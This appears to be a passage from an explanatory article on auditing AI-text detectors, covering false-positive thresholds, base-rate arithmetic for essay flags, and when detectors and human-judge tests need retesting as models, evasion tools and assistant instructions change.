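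They should also come from the people whom the institution will judge. Jabarian and Imas used novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews, which may be a poor guide to student essays. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that a leading detector was more likely to flag careful, formal essays by native English speakers than some AI text. It attributes this to AI writing now being more predictable than most professional writing, so a detector that relies on predictability will flag the most polished writers. A threshold set on casual blog posts could therefore produce more false positives at a law school than its cap allows.

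A detector can stay within its cap on false alarms and still put many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose an AI wrote 200 of 20,000 essays, and a detector with a 0.5 percent false-alarm rate catches three-quarters of the AI essays. It flags 150 AI essays and 99 human ones, so about 40 percent of the accused are innocent.

A cap can also apply to human examiners. If they rate their confidence, the institution can set a threshold by testing them on human-written essays, then act only on ratings above it.

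### When to test again

Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, language models and evasion tools to keep changing, so they call for regular public audits, like bank stress tests. Institutions could then reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. A new evasion tool is a good reason for an extra audit. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, which rewrites text to avoid detection, GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages of most kinds, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

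Tests on ordinary users need to be repeated when the model or the public changes. In Zhao and colleagues' study, judges still relied on a clue that had helped identify GPT-4's answers but no longer worked for GPT-5's. Each new round should use the same wording, new judges from the same population and at least one unchanged older model.

Researchers need to retest a claim of equivalence whenever a better detector appears. Retesting takes little work if they kept the original texts, since they can run the new detector on them without recruiting new participants.

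New instructions can matter as much as a new model, as they did when transcript readers judged GPT-4o. If the bank rewrites its assistant's instructions so that it sounds friendlier, it should run the whole test again.
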